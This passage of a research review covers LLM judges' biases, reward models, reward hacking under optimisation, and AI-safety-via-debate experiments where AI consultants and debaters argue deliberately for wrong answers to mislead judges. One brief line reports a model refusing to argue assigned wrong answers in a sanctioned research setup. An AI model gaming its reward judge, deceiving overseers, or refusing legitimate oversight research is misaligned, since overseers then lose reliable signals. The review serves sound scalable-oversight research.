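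Reversals also limit accuracy. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that when one response is better and the judge reverses, exactly one of its two verdicts is right. The judge therefore averages 50% on those pairs. If it reverses on a quarter of all pairs, it can't average more than 87.5% over both orders, even if it gets every other pair right.

The direction of the bias varies by judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on a set of summaries and favoured the second summary in 794 of them, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall lean. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges with no clear order effect in either condition.

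The usual remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This removes the bias but discards many verdicts, and for qwen3.5 most pairs would have no winner. If the judge gives graded verdicts, *The Format is the Filter* (2026) offers a way to keep more of the information. Its scale runs from +2 (the first response is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Suppose the verdict is +2 when a response comes first and 0 when it comes second. The judge's preference for that response is half the difference between the two verdicts, which is 1, and its preference for the first position is half their sum, which is also 1.

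*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that reversals matter less than they seem to, because most occur when the responses are about equally good. A small extension of the Bradley-Terry model, of a kind *DIAL* (2026) traces to the 1970s, shows why. Suppose coming first adds 1 to a response's score. A response that is better by 0.5 then wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, so the likely winner depends on the order. A response that is better by 3 is the likely winner in either order, winning 98% and 88% of the time.

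Brocai and Becker had six small models compare school texts by how easy they are to understand, and student essays by quality. They turned the verdicts into rankings and compared these with human ratings. The table shows three of the models.

| Judge | Material | Same verdict in both orders | Closest quarter of pairs | Furthest quarter of pairs | Reversals favouring the first text | Correlation with human ranking |
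|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | School texts | 78% | 72% | 90% | 61% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | School texts | 80% | 66% | 96% | 97% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | School texts | 22% | 9% | 46% | 100% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Essays | 79% | 74% | 85% | 21% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Essays | 73% | 62% | 84% | 3% | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Essays | 34% | 19% | 53% | 100% | 0.67 |

Gemma-3-4B reversed its choice on most pairs and still ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano. Across all the judges and both kinds of material, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the pairs furthest apart. Its correlation with overall consistency was 0.56, which could be chance with only 12 data points. The table shows that GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first text in one task and the second in the other, so correcting for the bias measured on one task could make its judgements on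 the other worse.

This defence works for rankings, where each text takes part in many comparisons and errors average out. It's weaker for a supervisor choosing between two drafts of one document, since there is only one comparison. Brocai and Becker also accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve, for example on leaderboards where the top models are nearly equal.

### Comparing or scoring

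Judges also tend to favour responses that are longer or sound more confident. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this depends on how the judge gives its verdict. They took pairs of chatbot responses from the benchmark MT-Bench and recorded which one each of four open models preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change facts or correct errors. The judges' preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons. When the same judges scored each response separately from 1 to 7, it flipped in only 9%.

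Those figures measure changes of mind, not mistakes, and the rewriting may have improved some responses. Tripathi and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where they used prompts with three formatting rules that a program can check and gave the judges two responses that followed all three. The judges were told to consider only the rules and could declare a tie. They declared ties in 2% to 7% of comparisons, although when they scored the two responses separately, the scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases.

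The researchers then paired a response that followed every rule with one that broke some of them. Making the rule-breaking response more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of pairwise verdicts, especially when it broke only one or two rules, but hardly affected accuracy based on separate scores. More assertive responses also moved the weakest chatbots up a leaderboard built from pairwise verdicts, with a smaller effect on one built from scores.

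Scores are stable partly because they are coarse. A judge that gives both responses a 6 can't favour either one, whether for a good reason or a bad one. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference overall between scoring and comparing, partly because many models gave every response the same score. When scores did vary, they could be much better than comparisons. For coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B reached an agreement of 0.353 by scoring and 0.245 by comparing, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

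In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good responses, 50 times each way. On a ten-point scale, the two responses' average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges still picked winners. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority for that pair. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate weak or non-existent differences. But both responses averaged above 9, which left little room for the better one to score higher, so a consistent preference in the comparisons could reflect a real difference that the scores didn't show.

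The main argument for judging responses in pairs is that people and models often find it easier to compare than to rate. Two teachers may agree on which of two essays is better even if one would score them 9 and 7 and the other 6 and 4. The school texts that Brocai and Becker used come from a dataset built by asking teachers which of two texts students would find easier.

Comparisons also help when someone has to choose between responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four drafts with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74, well below the best draft's 0.90.

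Scoring responses separately doesn't remove order effects either, because the order of the criteria in a judge's rubric can change the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the criteria changed which response came top in 21% to 38% of cases even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge by the paper's main measure.

Comparisons can contradict each other in a way that scores can't. Tripathi and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 7.6% of samples from one dataset. Brocai and Becker found no full cycles, in which C also beats A. Most of the contradictions they found involved ties, as when a judge can't tell A from B or B from C but can tell A from C. We would expect this from a judge that notices only larger differences.

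The two methods can also be combined. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) adds comparisons to the training of small judges that later assess single responses.

### From two candidates to four

RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models, pairs a good response with a bad one and checks whether the model scores the good one higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) changed both the number of candidates and the prompts. Most questions now have one good response and three bad ones, which lowers the chance baseline from 50% to 25%. Most of the prompts are new and come from real users, and the test adds difficult areas such as following exact instructions. Scores fell by about 20 points on average.

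Malik and colleagues list both scores for 17 reward models they trained. Excluding three deliberately weak ones, the models average 83% on the old test and 64% on the new one. Correcting for guessing lowers these averages to 66% and 52%, so the gap shrinks from 19 points to 14.

That correction doesn't fully remove the effect of the extra candidates. By the signal detection calculation, a judge that gets 83% of pairs right should get about 66% right with four candidates, even if its ability to tell good from bad stays the same. The actual average was 64%. By this estimate, the extra candidates explain nearly all of the drop, and the new prompts lowered these models' accuracy by only about two points.

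The estimate is rough, because it rests on the usual signal detection assumptions and one of the six areas in the new test uses a different scoring rule. Scores also vary widely around the average. One of the better models scored 91% at spotting off-topic responses but 44% at checking exact instructions.

A cleaner test uses the same material with different numbers of candidates. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) ran this test on judges of research agents and found them less accurate at picking the best of several candidates than at picking the better of two. It concludes that the judges are less reliable when there are more candidates. But raw accuracy falls as candidates are added even if the judges are equally reliable, so the drop alone doesn't support that conclusion.

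The area with its own scoring rule covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets a higher mark if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the right answers. This tests whether the size of a score gap is meaningful, which ordinary pairs don't test. Because each question includes right answers, the test still can't show whether the model would recognize a set of responses that are all wrong.

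### Training against the judge

A test on pairs measures how well a judge compares responses that someone else selected. When a model trains against the judge, the judge's own scores determine which responses are selected. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias, and random noise. Selecting for high scores therefore favors responses whose scores were raised by bias or noise, as well as responses that are better.

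Suppose a judge is nearly perfect but gives the top score to any response with a certain kind of fake citation, which appears in one response in a thousand. The flaw would barely affect the judge's accuracy on a test of 1,000 pairs. But if a developer generates 1,000 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that the draft it keeps will have such a citation. Reinforcement learning with this judge can make these citations common.

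*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found early evidence of this. Optimising against a reward model trained on human comparisons first improved summaries and then made them worse. Gao and colleagues measured the effect more precisely by using a large reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they used these to train and check smaller reward models, which they then optimised against. The true score rose at first and later fell. When they picked the best of n responses, it followed

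R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. If the judge's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would keep rising, only more slowly than the judge's. The fall therefore means that some errors were of a different kind, such as errors that grow as responses become more unusual.

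Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy on pairs predicts the results of using it to select responses or train a model. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then treated each in turn as the ground truth for the other nine. Accuracy had a rank correlation with the results, as measured by the ground-truth model, of 0.75 for picking the best of n responses and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy was therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different results. Tests with five responses per prompt predicted the results slightly better than tests with two.

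Malik and colleagues similarly found that a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it picks the best of several drafts, but not always how well it trains a chatbot. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 drafts, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the results. In reinforcement learning, a reward model that scored about 50% on the benchmark raised a chatbot's average on a set of standard tests from 54.1 to 60.2, while one that scored 73% raised it only to 54.5. The first reward model started from the same model as the chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The second started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but had different later training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that benchmark scores can mislead in general because the responses a chatbot produces in training may differ greatly from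 those in the benchmark.

Judges of single responses have the same weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model to decide whether each solution was correct. In the basic version of the experiment, the reward kept rising while the trained model's accuracy peaked at 73% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less accurate during training.

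In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) show that a few judging errors can train a model to refuse questions it could answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a strict model as judge. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama answered correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. When tested after training on new questions, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. Its overall accuracy and its rate of "I don't know" answers did not reveal the loss.

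Some evidence from image generation suggests that relative rewards help. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) kept the same reward model but replaced each image's score with the share of other images in its group that it beat. This greatly reduced a drift towards dark images that appeared when the image generator trained on the raw scores. A likely reason is that an image gets the same reward for a narrow win as for a huge one, so training no longer favours extreme scores. The result is compatible with Tripathi and colleagues' finding that side-by-side verdicts are easier to sway with style, because here the reward model still scored each image on its own and the wins were calculated from those scores.

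## Debates in which the judge picks between two given answers

When a judge can't tell which of two responses is better, the AI systems that wrote them might be able to help. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards a copy only for winning.

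Suppose a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only needs to know enough to settle the last point in dispute. Debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that's true, a debater should open with the best answer it can find, because the opponent can beat a worse answer by naming a better one.

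Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory. A judge who can run only quick checks can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check, after hearing one unopposed answer. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in games such as Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The debaters in this proposal choose what to argue. They may give the same answer or argue that nobody can settle the question, and neither has to lie. In their experiment, however, Irving and colleagues made one player honest and the other a liar. Both players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that had learned to recognize digits from a few random pixels.

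With four random pixels from an image, the classifier acting as judge picked the right digit out of ten 48.2% of the time. When an honest player and a liar chose the four pixels, and any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won 59.7% of the time. When the liar also had to name its false digit in advance, and the judge compared only the two claimed digits, the honest player won on 85.2% of images, even though an image counted as a win only if the honest player beat all nine possible lies.

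More than two thirds of the improvement therefore came from fixing the two answers in advance. Irving and colleagues think this helped because the liar could no longer change its answer. The judge also could no longer pick one of the other eight digits by mistake.

### A debate about a hidden story

Later experimenters took both answers from a dataset. Several used QuALITY, a set of four-option reading comprehension questions about long texts. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues chose hard questions about science-fiction stories and kept two options for each, the right answer and the wrong option that careful readers had most often called the best distractor.

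The judge sees the question and both answers but not the story. In an assigned debate, two debaters who have read the story are each given one answer to defend. They can show the judge short quotations, which the software marks as genuine.

In one debate, the judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story *The Cool War*, sold small arms to some Cubans. Answer A was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and answer B was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge initially gave each answer a 50% chance of being correct. The debater for B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The debater for A quoted a report that the police had found weapons on two Cuban agents, who said a fat little Russian had framed them.

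The judge leaned towards B at 70% and asked both sides for more. After another round, the debater for A showed that Pashkov had taken an invoice from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car. The judge noticed that all the evidence for A came later in the story than the evidence for B, and that the debater for B had not contested it. The judge ended at 99% for A, the correct answer.

Michael and colleagues also used this question in a consultancy, where a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. They assigned the expert answer B. The judge could see answer A on the screen and asked what a dishonest debater would quote in its favour. The expert mentioned the arrests, called them a tough sell, and left out the planted invoice. After eleven turns the judge chose B with 60% confidence. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts to illustrate the difference, so they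 don't show how often it occurs.

As in other two-answer formats, the judge's task is easier because exactly one answer is right. A guess is correct half the time, and any weakness in the case for one answer counts in favour of the other. The debate adds a debater who has read the story and is trying to win by arguing for the right answer.

Michael and colleagues wanted to know whether judges could find the truth, so they assigned the answers to make sure that one debater was defending it. They also told judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. That answer is not always true, and 13% of the wrong verdicts in debates involved a faulty question.

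### Results when the judge cannot read the text

Michael and colleagues ran 413 debates and consultancies with 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with people. The debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate no longer had an advantage, and judges chose correctly in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

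The difference came mainly from how well the experts lied. Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 lied so badly that judges were right more often when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than a right one (74%). The two-option format matters here because a judge who catches the consultant lying can infer that the other answer is right, while a person who catches a chatbot in a false statement still doesn't know the right answer.

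Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 drafts of each argument and kept the one that another copy, without access to the story, rated most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds, and they limited every debate and consultancy transcript to 900 words.

| Study | Judges | Experts | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
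|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The last column includes estimates based on how well other readers answered the questions.

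Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. When both debaters were more persuasive, the judge was more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The debate result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train models by rewarding them for winning debates, since the reward requires no knowledge of the right answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters this way and again found that judges became more accurate as the debaters improved.

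Chance may be too low a baseline for these debates, because judges can score above 50% without reading any arguments. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a model based on Claude 2 scored 67% with the same information on 500 QuALITY questions. It scored 73% when it also read arguments, and 78% after it was trained as a judge and the debaters were trained too. The debates therefore added 6 points before training and 11 after, whereas a comparison with guessing would suggest gains of 23 and 28.

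### When both sides have the same information

In all these experiments the debaters had read something that the judge had not. Future supervisors may instead have all the relevant facts but be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using 128 questions from each of nine datasets. They reduced the multiple-choice questions to two options, the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

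Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. It did less well against direct answering, in which the judge picks an answer after seeing only the question and both options. On the three datasets where the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate clearly helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Judges did better still when they could read the article.

On the five text datasets with no hidden article, which covered mathematics, logic and general knowledge, Gemma 7B was less accurate with debate than when it answered directly. Debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. On the last dataset, whose questions included images, debate made no significant difference.

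Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges had been trained to answer questions rather than weigh debates, so training them as judges might change the result. They also found that three rounds were no better than one. If debate works by exposing lies step by step, as Irving and colleagues proposed, more rounds should help, at least on questions hard enough to need them.

### Letting the model choose its side

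In ordinary use, a model argues for the answer it would choose itself. Kenton and colleagues therefore studied open consultancy, where the consultant argues for its own choice of answer, and open debate, where one debater chooses an answer and its opponent argues for the other. For both, they reused conversations in which the model had been assigned the same answer it gave when asked directly. The model's direct answer was right for 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

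In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Judges in open debate were somewhat less accurate than those in open consultancy when the first debater was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong. On questions with a hidden article, judges were still more accurate overall in open consultancy, because the model was usually right, and so were judges who went along with it.

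That success is of little use to a supervisor, who most needs to know when the model is wrong. If developers train a model on verdicts from open consultancy, they risk reinforcing its mistakes along with its correct answers. Open debate is better at exposing the model's mistakes, but having only two options helps it. When the first debater picks the wrong answer, its opponent is assigned the right one. With four options, or no fixed options, the opponent might defend another wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest that future experiments let both debaters choose their answers, even if they choose the same one, which would be closer to the original proposal.

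### What to compare debate with

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model learns to convince people whether or not it is right. They assigned the wrong answer half the time so that guessing would earn 50%, as in debate. This makes consultancy easy to beat. If a judge believes a consultant who is right with probability h and one who is wrong with probability f, the judge's accuracy is

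½h + ½(1 − f) = ½ + (h − f)/2.

If half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer, a judge who believes every consultant scores exactly 50%. The model judge in Khan and colleagues' study came close to this, believing the consultant about 90% of the time, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024). Together with the judge's accuracy of 54%, this implies that it believed about 94% of the consultants who were right and 86% of those who were wrong.

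The signal detection calculation from the first section shows how much debate could gain from adding a second advocate. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, f was 40%, so h must have been about 88% if the two kinds of consultancy were equally common. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.43. A judge with that sensitivity who heard independent cases for both answers would be right 84% of the time, the same as the human judges in debates. The exact match is partly luck, but it means debate's 10-point advantage is no evidence that rebuttals helped. For the model judge, the same calculation predicts 63%, well below the actual 76%, so something besides the second advocate was helping.

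Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that accuracy is the wrong measure to begin with. Imagine a judge who lets the model pick an answer and always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would look excellent while supervising nothing. They propose measuring how much a model gains by arguing for the truth:

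agent score difference = log p_T − log p_F,

where p_T is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, and p_F is the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing a model argue for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29. The judge who always believes the model gives both a probability of 1, so the difference is 0 and the model has no incentive to be truthful. In a debate between identical models writing at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript either way, so p_F = 1 − p_T and the measure depends only on how much the judge believes the truth.

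Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on 100 school mathematics problems, each with its right answer and a plausible wrong one written by a language model. They used squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite values, which simplifies their formula to 2(p_T − p_F), with a maximum of 2. The table also converts each score into the average probability the judge assigned to the right answer when the model was equally likely to argue for either side.

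| What the judge heard | Agent score difference | Average probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

The conversion is ½ + (p_T − p_F)/2, which has the same form as the accuracy formula for consultancy. The squared-error version therefore ranks methods in the same order as this average probability. The measure adds a score of zero for blind trust and an incentive for truthfulness that researchers can compare across methods without predicting which side a future model would choose.

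Judges scored highest after a debate, but only a few points above judges who heard no arguments. After consultancy, they scored far below that baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that asking the consultant questions made the judge easier to manipulate, since a single argument did no such harm. However, they also told consultants that it didn't matter whether their answers or arguments were correct, while the models that wrote single arguments received the same prompt as the debaters.

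### Models that could not defend wrong answers

The *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to test debate with a large gap in expertise and no hidden text. Judges who had never programmed saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which was right. They could search the web and question the models. Two pilots in 2024 had five judges each.

In the first pilot, which used easy programs and GPT-4 Turbo, judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and all 10 consultancies. In the second, which used harder programs and Claude 3 Opus, they were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies. With so few cases, the differences between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance.

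The researchers dropped the project mainly because the models could not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions and made too many mistakes when arguing either side of harder ones. For example, one program counted the sentences beginning with "I" followed by a space, so it returned 0 for the input "Hello world". A consultant assigned to argue for 1 claimed that the input met the condition through an abstract, conceptual logic, but the judge was not persuaded. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the right answer.

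The answer options may also have helped the judge. In one question from the first pilot, the program's last line returned two numbers in round brackets. The right answer was also in round brackets, but the wrong one was in square brackets. A judge could have spotted the mismatch without understanding the program.

The write-up does not treat the pilots as evidence against debate, because judges who can see through nearly every dishonest consultant don't need debate to protect them. That is fair, but it also means that an assigned debate is only as informative as the best argument the model makes for an answer it may know to be wrong. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, so poor arguments may be less of an obstacle now, but refusals could still be one.

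### Settling disagreements without a contest

One way to avoid forcing models to defend wrong answers is to use questions on which they already disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) reports results on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions for which exactly one of two expert models had chosen the right answer. In the debates, each model defended its own answer for up to five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models worked together to find the source of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then gave the verdict.

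| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both experts, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger expert's original answer | 64.6% |

Exactly one expert was right each time, so choosing between their answers at random would score 50%. Debate raised the judge's accuracy by 30 points, but to no more than 50%, so the whole improvement could have come from narrowing a long list of options to two. Separate arguments beat debate in 8 of the 12 combinations of dataset, judge and expert pair, which again suggests that hearing both sides can help even when the experts don't respond to each other.

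Disagreement resolution did better than a coin toss, but the judge contributed little. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the method's accuracy depended almost entirely on which expert persuaded the other. On average, it was slightly less accurate than the stronger expert's original answers, but a supervisor could rely on those answers only by knowing which expert was stronger. With more capable judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

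Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest and generally reliable, but Irving and colleagues designed debate for models that might not be. If two copies of a model make the same mistake or both try to deceive the judge, the judge learns nothing from their agreement. A selection rule that keeps only questions that exactly one expert answers correctly excludes such cases from the test.

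### Two options or hidden information

Debate most clearly improves on direct answering when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. All nine of Kenton and colleagues' datasets gave the judge two options, but debate reliably helped only when the judge could not read the article the question was about. Two experiments from 2022, described by Michael and colleagues, fit this pattern. Judges had 90 seconds with the text, and one or two turns of debate did not significantly improve their answers. But the debates were short and judges could not ask questions, so access to the text may not be the only reason debate did not help.

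Khan and colleagues note that without genuine quotations, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who had not read the original could not tell. Debates about mathematics or policy would need some other evidence that a judge can check.

Other findings also depend on there being two options, including judges' success at getting the right answer from a consultant's lie and the automatic correction in open debate when the first debater is wrong. The size of the scores depends on it too. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* guessed that keeping all four QuALITY options would lower accuracy but might increase debate's advantage over some baselines, because the judge would hear four arguments and learn more of the story. None of these studies ran the same debates with two options and with four to test this.

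A good defence of the two-option format is that it could in principle cover any disputed claim, including claims in an answer that a model wrote itself. Michael describes debate as training copies of a model to argue yes or no about any answer. For example, they could argue for and against the claim "Bali is the best destination". As long as the claim is clear enough to be true or false, one side must be right, even without an answer key.

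Rephrasing the question this way keeps the two advocates but loses other advantages. The judge can now reject Bali without learning where to go instead. The labels are also no longer balanced, so a judge who always sides with a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90%. A long policy report contains hundreds of claims, so someone must also decide which ones to debate and how much each matters.

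Sometimes a developer does need to compare two answers that may both be wrong, for instance to decide which one to reward in training. Michael lists this as an underexplored problem. Anthropic's 2023 plan included a possible remedy, which is to let a debate end undecided if neither side makes a convincing case. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment showed some of the necessary caution. When the researchers discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges had answered 94% of those correctly. But one of the two answers was always right in that experiment, as in all the others described here, so nobody knows whether the judges would have been as cautious when both were wrong.

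## Debates over an answer the model wrote itself

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako let both debaters write their own answers to programming and reasoning problems, with a weaker model as judge. Both answers could therefore be wrong, and when they were, the judge often accepted a plausible argument for one of them. Reading the debate made this more likely. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions.

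*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a second experiment, called proposer-critic debate. A model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution and gives reasons. After both have argued, a weaker model, the judge, labels the solution correct or incorrect. The judge has no rival solution to compare it with, and the critic is never required to argue against its own assessment. The baseline is the open consultancy that Kenton and colleagues used, in which the judge sees only the proposer's arguments.

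The experiment needed problems with a reliable answer key. In the February work on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges approved 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues later traced this to faulty tasks. One task calls for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test passes only a series with nine. Language models audited all 1,140 tasks and found problems in 646.

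They switched to 976 competitive programming problems with better tests and to the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and a grid is correct only if every cell matches the target.

### Why accuracy can mislead

The proposers solved between 60% and 74% of the problems, so a judge could reach the same accuracy by approving everything. To avoid rewarding this, Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. For each class,

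F1 = 2a/(2a + b + c),

where a is the number of solutions the judge rightly puts in the class, b is the number it wrongly puts there, and c is the number it misses. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

Suppose two judges each label 100 solutions, of which 80 are correct.

| | Approves everything | Examines each solution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions approved | 80 | 64 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 0 | 16 |
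| Wrong solutions approved | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for "correct" | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| F1 for "incorrect" | 0 | 0.62 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Both judges have the same accuracy, but the first gives a developer no help in deciding which solutions to reward.

Macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split, as a reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments pointed out in a comment on the team's online write-up. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it approves half of them and 0.40 when it approves 90%. Since consultancy makes judges more approving, debate could score higher than consultancy without helping judges tell right from wrong.

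In reply, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*When does debate help a weak judge*, June 2026) calculated what random judges with the same approval rates would score. For one pair of models, random judges would score 0.498 after debate and 0.487 after consultancy, a difference of about one point, compared with a measured gain of 14. Plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points for the three pairs where debate helped.

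### Where the critic helped

The table shows the results for the five pairings. A false approval is a verdict that accepts a wrong solution, and the table reports false approvals as a share of all verdicts.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | False approvals, consultancy | False approvals, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 18.3% | 8.3% |
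| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 0.69 | 0.83 | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 0.78 | 0.79 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.74 | 0.74 | 13.3% | 14.9% |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points on three pairings and made no significant difference on the other two. Where it helped, false approvals fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions that judges rejected barely changed. False approvals are the more harmful mistake in training because they reward a model for bad work.

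Judges still approved many wrong answers after debate. About 26% of Qwen3.5-122B's programs were wrong, which implies that its judge approved roughly 61% of the wrong ones after consultancy and 33% after debate. Opus 4.5 approved about 70% of wrong grids after consultancy and 47% after debate.

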